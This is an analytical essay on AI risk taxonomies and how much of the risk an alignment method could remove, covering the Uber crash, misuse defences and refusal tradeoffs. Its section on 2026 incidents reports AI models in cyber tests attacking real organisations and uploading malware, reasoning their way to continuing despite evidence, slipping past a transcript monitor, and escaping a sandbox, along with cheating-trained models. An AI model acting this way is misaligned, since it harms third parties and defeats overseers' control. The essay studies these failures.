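Shah and colleagues interpret the word "knowingly" very broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if its cause lies in the system or its training and the designers would not endorse it, even if the system couldn't put that cause into words. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, although many people would call this an error. A system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, has made a mistake. A narrower reading of "knowingly" would move cases such as the loan model from misalignment to mistakes. An alignment method would then appear to address fewer harms, even though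 the method itself had not changed.

Shah and colleagues then concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and leave out mistakes and structural risks for quite different reasons. They exclude mistakes mainly because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. Since mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on an AI's errors as on human ones. Developers can test systems in stages, keep them away from decisions with extreme stakes, and check each action before it takes effect. Shah and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as an AI scientist that invents a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, or an army that deploys an unreliable system because its rivals might.

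They leave out structural risks because these form a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and because they are much harder for a developer to address when the answer may require new norms or institutions, not because they are unlikely. They think a single technical solution is unlikely to deal with all or most structural problems. Better alignment could still help, because regulators could then require models to follow rules that are too fuzzy to write as code. They also call governance at least as important as the technical work.

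These are sensible choices for a company deciding what its researchers should work on, but they can mislead anyone calculating coverage. Suppose, as before, that accident risk is 20 per cent, misuse risk 10 per cent and structural risk 15 per cent, all independent. Suppose also that the accident risk consists of a 4 per cent risk from mistakes and a risk of about 17 per cent from misalignment. (These add up to more than 20 because some futures would contain both.) A perfect method against misalignment, used everywhere, would lower total risk from 38.8 to 26.6 per cent, a coverage of 32 per cent. Someone who treated every accident as misalignment would calculate a coverage of 39 per cent. Someone who counted only the two areas in DeepMind's scope would calculate that risk fell from 25 to 10 per cent, a coverage of 60 per cent.

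### Six scenarios under three classifications

The table compares six possible disasters and shows where the classifications agree. Its last column gives the effect on each disaster if everyone used a perfect method for intent alignment. Such a method would still leave room for honest errors.

| Scenario | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Would alignment prevent it? |
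|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | Accident | Misalignment | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Yes |
| Terrorists make a pathogen with an AI's help | Misuse | Misuse | Criminal weaponization | No, if the AI serves its user |
| AI weakens nuclear deterrence and a war follows | Structural | Structural | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference | No |
| An automated economy stops serving people | Structural | Structural | Diffusion of responsibility | Disputed |
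| A leader seizes power with obedient AI | Misuse | Misuse, or no clear area | State weaponization | No |
| An AI's error brings down a power grid | Accident | Mistake | Worse than expected | No |

The method clearly succeeds only on the takeover. It fails on the power grid, the other accident in the 2019 division. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. A perfectly aligned agent with the same information would do the same. This failure probably matters very little for existential risk, since a country can recover from a blackout, but it would matter much more in a total that included every serious harm.

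The pathogen is harder to judge because "aligned" could mean following the user's wishes or the developer's. If the AI serves whoever is typing, the method helps the terrorists. If it reliably follows the developer's intentions, and the developer has ruled out helping with weapons, it refuses. Shah and colleagues treat training a model to refuse harmful requests as a measure against misuse. They back it up with monitoring and with security against theft, because a thief can often remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. A developer's success at making models follow its intentions could therefore reduce risk from misuse as well as misalignment, two of their four areas, so counting only misalignment would miss part of the benefit.

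In the war scenario, AI surveillance exposes a country's hidden missiles and submarines. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain, a country that fears it could no longer retaliate has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The fighting itself need not involve AI. The surveillance systems have all done what their operators wanted, so an alignment method has nothing to correct. In the accountability tree, the scenario's classification depends on how many countries built the systems. Responsibility is diffuse if several did. A single country that knew the danger was wilfully indifferent, or was weaponizing AI if it wanted the ability to strike first.

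The automated economy is a short version of Critch and Russell's "production web" story. Researchers disagree about whether such a world could arise if every system in it were aligned.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats a power grab with obedient AI as one of several catastrophic risks that remain after AI is aligned. It adds that such misuse might fail for years and then succeed once the AI systems, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. DeepMind's four areas don't cover a power grab by a leader who controls the developer. It isn't misuse in DeepMind's sense, because the leader isn't acting against the developer's intent, and it isn't structural either, because changing that one person's behaviour would prevent the harm.

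Someone using the 2019 division to estimate the method's coverage would probably choose accidents, and wrongly include the grid failure. With DeepMind's areas, they would choose misalignment and get the right answer, at least for a system that serves its user. No type in the accountability tree would work, because none consists only of harms that alignment would prevent. The takeover and the grid failure can both be "worse than expected", and the takeover and the war can both be "willful indifference". This doesn't count against the tree for its own purpose of finding out who should have acted differently, but a forecaster can't derive an alignment method's coverage from the probability of any of its types.

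### Counting catalogued risks

The method clearly prevents one of the six scenarios, but that fraction doesn't measure how much of the risk it removes. The prevented scenario, a takeover, might be more likely than the other five put together, or far less likely than any of them. Adding three more kinds of cyberattack to the list would change the fraction to one in nine without changing the danger.

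This mistake is easier to make with a large database than with six invented rows. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They coded the causes of the 1,480 risks whose original descriptions gave enough detail. The coding records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

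AI caused 42 per cent of the risks that could be coded, and humans caused 38 per cent. The rest came from interactions between the two or had no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. About 62 per cent of the risks arose after deployment and 13 per cent before it.

The 42 per cent figure is a share of entries in a database, so it does not measure how much AI risk technical methods could deal with. Slattery and colleagues come close to encouraging that reading when they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. If one framework lists ten separate privacy harms and another covers human extinction in a single line, privacy gets ten entries and extinction gets one. Similarly, only 7 per cent of the frameworks include risks from interactions among several AI systems, but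 this shows what people have written about, not how often such systems will cause trouble. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

Even as a count, the 42 per cent would be the wrong figure for an alignment method, because it includes errors like the one that brought down the grid as well as deliberate action by a misaligned AI. Intent separates the two, since a takeover is an expected result of the AI's pursuit of its goal and the blackout isn't. But terrorists also act intentionally, so intent has to be combined with cause. The number of entries with both an AI as the cause and an intended result can't be worked out from the overall percentages for cause and intent.

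Governments have a much shorter list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers eight kinds of risk in three groups:

- Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
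- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Loss of control, the main target of alignment research, is one of the eight risks on the list, where it is grouped with fabricated facts and flawed computer code. That doesn't mean it accounts for an eighth of the danger. The list also changes with editorial decisions. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Removing those topics made loss of control a larger part of the list without making it any more likely.

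The word "systemic" can also mislead. In this grouping it means risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Neither definition quite matches what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by "structural". A few military surveillance systems could unsettle nuclear deterrence without widespread deployment, so a forecaster who equated systemic with structural risk might leave out the war scenario.

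### Why the areas don't add up

Adding up the probabilities estimated for each area would still not give the total risk. Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Some harms belong to more than one area, which would make the sum too high. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. For such cases they recommend combining the countermeasures from both areas, which is reasonable engineering advice but doesn't help a forecaster decide which area's probability should include them. Other harms, like the leader who controls the developer, may not belong to any area, which would make the sum too low.

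The four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also make one another worse. In one of their examples, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with harmful aims obtains it. In another, a hurried research team mistakes progress in capabilities for progress in safety, which speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the result. An arms race could also make a loss of control deadlier by giving AI systems more powerful weapons.

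If a race makes misalignment more likely, then the amount of risk an alignment method can remove depends on what else people do about the race. Suppose the risks are again 20 per cent for accidents, 10 for misuse and 15 for structural harm, and a treaty slows the race, cutting structural risk to 5 per cent and accident risk to 10. The treaty alone would lower total risk by 15.8 percentage points, and a perfect fix for accidents alone would lower it by 15.3. These reductions add up to about 31 points, but the treaty and the fix together would lower total risk by only 24.3, because the treaty would already have halved the accident risk.

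## Accidents: when the AI does what nobody intended

A method that changes how an AI system behaves should help most with accidents. But accidents include both misalignment and honest errors, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for the other. Training an AI to stop when it can't finish a task honestly addresses misalignment, as does finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Neither would help a car that can't tell a pedestrian from a bicycle, which needs better sensors, better software or a backup that catches its errors. Some safeguards work regardless of why the system acts as it does, such as an independent brake, a test environment with no internet connection, or a filter that blocks dangerous commands. These can stop both kinds of accident if people install them and leave them on.

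### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the disabled emergency brake. They said engineers had turned it off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Business Insider, citing employees and internal documents, had reported that part of the motive was to impress Uber's new chief executive on a planned test ride.

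That account came out before the official investigation finished. MIT Technology Review pointed out in 2018 that the preliminary findings put the brake's reaction at about 1.3 seconds before impact but did not address whether this would have been soon enough.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation in November 2019. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names the operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

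The software performed badly too. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent a collision altogether.

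The brake that Uber had disabled was a separate system that Volvo fits as standard, and it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the investigators technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In Uber's own simulation, newer software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy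 or slowed a great deal.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that the brake would have prevented the death. The commentators who first blamed the car's vision were also right, because software that recognised and tracked the pedestrian properly would have saved her. Either fix could be credited with preventing nearly all of the harm, and so could an attentive operator. Better intent alignment would have prevented none of it, because the software had no aims that conflicted with Uber's and followed its design throughout.

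Competitive pressure's share is much harder to judge, since weaker pressure could have helped only by changing one of those other things. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which brake command would take priority. Uber could therefore fix the incompatibility in nine months once it had a strong enough reason. Pressure may explain why it hadn't done so earlier. It may also explain why Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience in safety management, but a company could be that careless even without rivals.

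The crash also exposed a difficulty for any method that makes failures rarer. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in an automated system that seldom fails. Suppose that a system fails once in 1,000 trips and its operator catches nine failures out of ten. If a new method cuts failures to one in 10,000 but the bored operator now catches only half of them, accidents fall from one in 10,000 trips to one in 20,000. The software has become ten times as reliable, and the road is only twice as safe. (These numbers are invented.)

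### Claude in real systems

The Uber crash was almost entirely an honest error. A group of accidents in 2026 came much closer to misalignment, though the company responsible did not think so at first.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking ability by having them break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four incidents, Claude models working on these exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The filters that normally block hacking were also off, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities.

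Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and arguably had reasonable grounds for treating what it found as part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added the fourth incident and changed the diagnosis. It identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

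The strongest evidence for the new diagnosis comes from an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen during the run, one piece at a time, and they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1 per cent of that evidence as real.

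Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, and changed the evidence. When there were clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route. This suggests that the model wasn't simply mistaken about where it was, since better evidence should then have changed what it did.

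The other incidents are more ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When Anthropic added a notice saying that access was not permitted, the model acted against the target in 23 per cent of reruns, down from 69 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator stopped it completely. This looks more like an error about permission, though a reckless one, since the model hardly ever checked. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work because of another configuration error.

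On Google DeepMind's broad definition of misalignment, all four incidents probably qualify. On a narrow one, perhaps only the Mythos 5 incident does.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. To see what better alignment might have done, it reran three of the transcripts with newer models, starting just before a harmful step. The table gives the approximate percentage of reruns in which each model did not take that step on its next turn.

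| Incident | Model originally involved | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

On average, Mythos 5.1 held back about four times in five and Opus 5 about half the time. But these figures cover a single turn, and the real runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, with many more chances to go wrong. In Anthropic's full simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 33 per cent, about three-fifths lower than for Mythos 5.

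I would not lean hard on that reduction, and neither does Anthropic.

The program that ran the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22 per cent of the simulated runs, a lower rate than either newer model, but it attacked a real company in four runs that were not simulated. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

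Correct configuration could therefore have prevented all of these incidents, and better alignment perhaps half or more. That ranking may not hold for more capable systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of that attack, none of its eight production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. As models get better at finding flaws, protection has to depend more on their not trying to escape.

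Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. How responsibility is divided in those cases would again depend on whether the models used an open connection or broke through a closed one.

The configuration error is the problem least likely to have come from competitive pressure. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, and such misunderstandings also happen in organisations that aren't in a hurry. Pressure is a more plausible cause of some decisions Anthropic made while training the models.

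### From a method to a prevented accident

The Volvo brake existed, worked and was already in the car, and the woman still died. Between the discovery of a method and the prevention of an accident, five things have to go right:

1. The method works.
2. It still works on the most capable systems.
3. The developers of those systems know about it.
4. They accept its cost.
5. They apply it correctly.

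In the coverage formula, knowledge and cost determine adoption, *q*, and the other three links determine effectiveness, *e*. If each of the five links is a fraction of the relevant risk, the method removes a share of that risk equal to their product. Suppose again that the risk from misalignment is about 17 per cent and the total risk from all causes is 38.8 per cent.

| Strength of the five links | Misalignment risk removed | Coverage of total risk |
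|---|---|---|
| All perfect | 100% | 32% |
| Each 90% | 59% | 19% |
| Each 80% | 33% | 10% |
| Four at 90%, one at 30% | 20% | 6% |

Five links can together lose two-fifths of the benefit even if each looks strong, and a single weak link can lose most of it. The fractions must be conditional, so that each link counts only the risk that got through the earlier links. If the same developers are ignorant, stingy and sloppy, and they are responsible for a fifth of the risk, the last three links together lose a fifth of the benefit. Multiplying three separate fractions of 80 per cent would wrongly suggest a loss of about half.

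Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how each link can weaken, even at a company that puts a lot of effort into alignment. One of its monitors reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. It would have caught two of the three incidents it was tested on, but it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic expects such checks to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

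Developers may be unsure whether a safeguard works and also find that it makes the model less useful, as happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of some practice tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It had little evidence that the tasks helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

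Later experiments suggested that this was a mistake. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and added a wider range of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now doubts that the tasks caused much laziness and thinks that leaving them out probably contributed to the model's misalignment. It had underrated an available method and rejected it partly because of a side effect that may not have existed. Weaker competition might have made usability matter less in that decision, but nobody has tested this.

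Correct application was also a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some training runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer.

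### Whether "accident" is the right word

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected mainly to dividing all AI risk into these two categories, which leaves no obvious place for negligence. If a developer knows about a danger and declines to pay for the remedy, "accident" seems the wrong word for the result. Krueger argued that the word makes a painfully obvious danger that people failed to take seriously sound unpredictable. "Misuse" is no better, since it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects reckless and negligent deployment by default, because most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

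Several researchers replied that accidents are often foreseeable and often somebody's fault. John Wentworth associates the word "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's classification, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

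Steven Byrnes defended the distinction itself, arguing that people need a way to separate catastrophes the AI's operators wanted from ones they didn't, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI killing everyone means the first kind. Byrnes also noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger agreed that the concepts are natural, and would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of a misaligned AI, since the dictator's aims wouldn't change the outcome. Bensinger also thought that replacing "accident" with "recklessness" would lead researchers who don't feel reckless to conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

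Byrnes and Bensinger have the stronger argument about how to sort harms. Whether a better-behaved AI would have prevented a harm depends on whether the operators wanted it, not on how much they were to blame. But Krueger's point matters for estimating coverage, because it concerns the fourth link. If most AI accidents will come from risks that developers understand and choose to take, a lack of methods is not the main problem, and a new method would help only if it were less burdensome than the ones developers already decline to use.

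If developers don't have enough reason to adopt a safety measure, someone has to change their incentives. When Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona did not require a company with an operator in the car to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risk of a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the state require companies to apply with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit.

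## Misuse: when the AI does what a harmful person wants

Misuse differs from the crash in Tempe and the break-ins by Claude because somebody wants the harm. A more obedient AI may simply help that person cause it more effectively. Whether alignment helps depends on who that person is and whether the AI puts anyone else's wishes first.

### Whose intentions the AI serves

Christiano defined intent alignment in terms of an AI's operator, but a single system can have several operators. A chatbot has a user who types requests, a company that trained it, and perhaps a government that can give the company orders.

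If the AI serves its user above everyone else, alignment helps a malicious user. A fraudster with an unreliable assistant has to check its work and will miss some of its errors, whereas an aligned assistant tries to carry out the fraud correctly. A method that makes AI more faithful to its users could therefore lower accident risk and raise misuse risk.

An AI that puts its developer's rules above the user's requests can refuse the user, as in the pathogen scenario. Better alignment helps it keep to those rules when a persuasive user argues against them, but the developer still has to write the rules, and the model has to recognise when they apply.

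If the wrongdoer is the developer, or a government that controls the developer, there is no independent developer whose wishes the AI could follow instead, and better alignment makes the harm easier. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse covers only use against the developer's wishes, so a forecaster who used it could report a low misuse risk without considering a company chief who wants to rule a country.

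Other definitions are wider. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as any intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, such as aligned AIs waging a war that ends in extinction, or AI tools making a totalitarian state permanent. Martin's definition also includes some slow social breakdowns that most writers would call structural.

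### Refusals, monitors and locks

The most direct way to apply alignment to misuse is refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be even better, but Shah and colleagues report that this has proved hard to achieve and may damage the model too much for legitimate users.

Other defences operate outside the model. Monitoring programs score conversations for signs of harm, sometimes by examining the model's internal activity, and human reviewers audit some of the conversations. Developers can restrict a dangerous ability to users they have vetted, and cut off anyone the monitor repeatedly flags. They can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, by letting fewer employees access them alone.

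Refusal training is the only one of these defences that depends on the model's own motives. A monitor can be a separate program, and a lock works equally well whether or not the model it protects is aligned. A method that solved alignment would therefore strengthen refusals but do less for the other defences, although a trustworthy predictor such as Bengio's Scientist AI could also improve monitoring.

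Developers test these defences by attacking their own systems. A real attacker might try much harder than an employee, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. These tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability. But Shah and colleagues say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the effectiveness, *e*, of a defence against misuse.

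Nearly all of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer can't monitor or withdraw that copy, and Anderljung and Hazell expect that people with full access could usually disable the built-in safeguards too. In effect, the copy now serves the intentions of whoever holds it instead of the developer's. Better alignment methods don't solve this, because that person can use them too.

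Adoption also works differently for misuse than for accidents. A fix for accidents makes a developer's own systems safer whether or not other developers adopt it. But if nine developers out of ten refuse to help attackers, the attackers can still go to the tenth. So *q*, the share of the risk that a widely used defence can reach, has to allow for people switching models. It may be fairly high for someone acting on impulse, who gives up after a refusal, and close to zero for a patient and well-funded group.

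### What a model can't see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers expect too much of refusals, even ones that work perfectly. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, with the harmful part behind the link, where the model that wrote the email has no access to it. A developer who wanted to prevent the model from ever helping with phishing would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

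Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. None of these users has to defeat the model's safeguards, so stronger safeguards wouldn't stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

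In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of giving the model more context. A model with access to a user's personal information could judge the user's intentions better, but this would violate the security principle of giving each component only the access it needs, and the information might leak. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, where attackers try to use what the model has produced. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a phishing message whoever wrote it, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders. They grant that alignment still hinders casual attackers.

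Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for phishing than for weapons. A developer can infer almost nothing about a user's purpose from one question about growing cells, but can infer more from a long project. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is far easier to identify a malicious account afterwards, from hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. Reviewing accounts in this way is a technical defence close to the model, though it requires the developer to host the model and keep records.

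The biological example is also dated. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. By early 2025 OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers but still stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

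*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the 2024 essay, objects to any blanket rule about where safeguards belong. The objection seems right, because models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably in some subjects than in others, and the damage from letting a harmful one through also varies by subject.

### The cost of refusing honest users

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh these two considerations. Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and describe it with two ratios.

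The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how well an intervention separates the two. It divides the share of misuses that the intervention catches by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake, then adjusts for how much it affects each use it catches. (They also define this ratio in words, the other way up, but their equation is the version that fits the argument.) Multiplying the two gives a simple test:

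value ratio × targetedness ratio = harm prevented ÷ benefit lost

A result above 1 means that the harm the intervention prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys, before counting running costs. The table applies the test to two invented filters. Each legitimate request is worth one unit, and a blocked request achieves nothing.

| | Filter on dangerous biology | Filter on persuasive emails |
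|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests per million legitimate ones | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm from each malicious request | 10,000 | 20 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 90% | 50% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 3% | 25% |
| Harm prevented | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Benefit lost | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Harm prevented ÷ benefit lost | 3 | 0.04 |

Both models do far more good than harm even without a filter. The biology filter is still worthwhile, because the rare misuses are so damaging and the filter catches most of them. But if it blocked 10 per cent of legitimate requests instead of 3, the benefits lost would outweigh the harm prevented. Real detectors can be much worse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for spotting AI-written text that caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. The tool was therefore about 3 times as likely to flag AI-written text as other text,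 whereas the invented biology filter is 30 times as likely to block a misuse as a legitimate request.

They expect later interventions to be better targeted, since an email provider or the police can see what somebody did with a model's output. For the same reason, societies mostly punish crimes instead of restricting everything a criminal might use. Restricting an ability makes more sense when later defences are weak, the possible harm is very large, or the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Their example of weak later defences is nuclear weapons, because a missile in flight is very difficult to stop.

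Chemical weapons show how the conditions combine. In 2021 two researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers keep such systems on their own servers, filter and log the systems' outputs, and approve exceptions for researchers who work on countermeasures. They acknowledge that people could still train their own systems, since this one used public software and data. They think checks by the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter even more.

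Refusals can also hinder defenders, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make their models useless for this work, defenders will lose a tool while determined attackers train their own models.

### Buying time

Safeguards on the most capable models may be worth having even if they eventually fail. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) separates two aims that people often confuse: controlling the most advanced models at any given moment, and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. The most advanced models cost more and more to train, so few organisations can build them. But once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and a task that needed a world-class computing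 cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

Permanently keeping a given ability from terrorists would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until anyone with a big enough plot of land is under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

But a delay gives people time to prepare. Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can screen DNA orders better, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their systems. Keeping the newest models private and recognising dangerous abilities earlier both lengthen the buffer.

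The value of the delay depends on how people use the time. Suppose that once an ability becomes public, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent a year, and that a year's work on defences would halve that chance.

| Response | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Safeguards delay the spread by a year | 8.6% |
| Defences, ready after a year | 5.4% |
| Both | 4.4% |

On these invented figures, most of the reduction in risk comes from the defences, and the delay alone achieves little. The delay matters more if the unprepared first year is especially dangerous. If the risk in that year were 5 per cent, the defences would leave a ten-year risk of 9.2 per cent without the delay, but still 4.4 per cent with it.

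Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They disagree with advocates of stricter control mostly about how long the benefit would last. In their 2026 essay they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, which is little time to overhaul a power grid's software. They warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a strategy that relied on restriction. Toner is also pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

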